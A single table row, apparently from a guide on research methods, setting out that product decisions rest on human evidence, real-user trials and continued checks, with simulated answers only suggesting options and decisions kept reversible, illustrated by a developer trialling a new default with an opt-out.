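| Deciding | Human evidence for each group affected, a trial of the decision with real users, and continued checks afterwards. Where no human record can exist, simulated answers only suggest options, and the decision stays reversible. | The developer tries the new default with some users, follows what happens to them, and lets them turn it off. |
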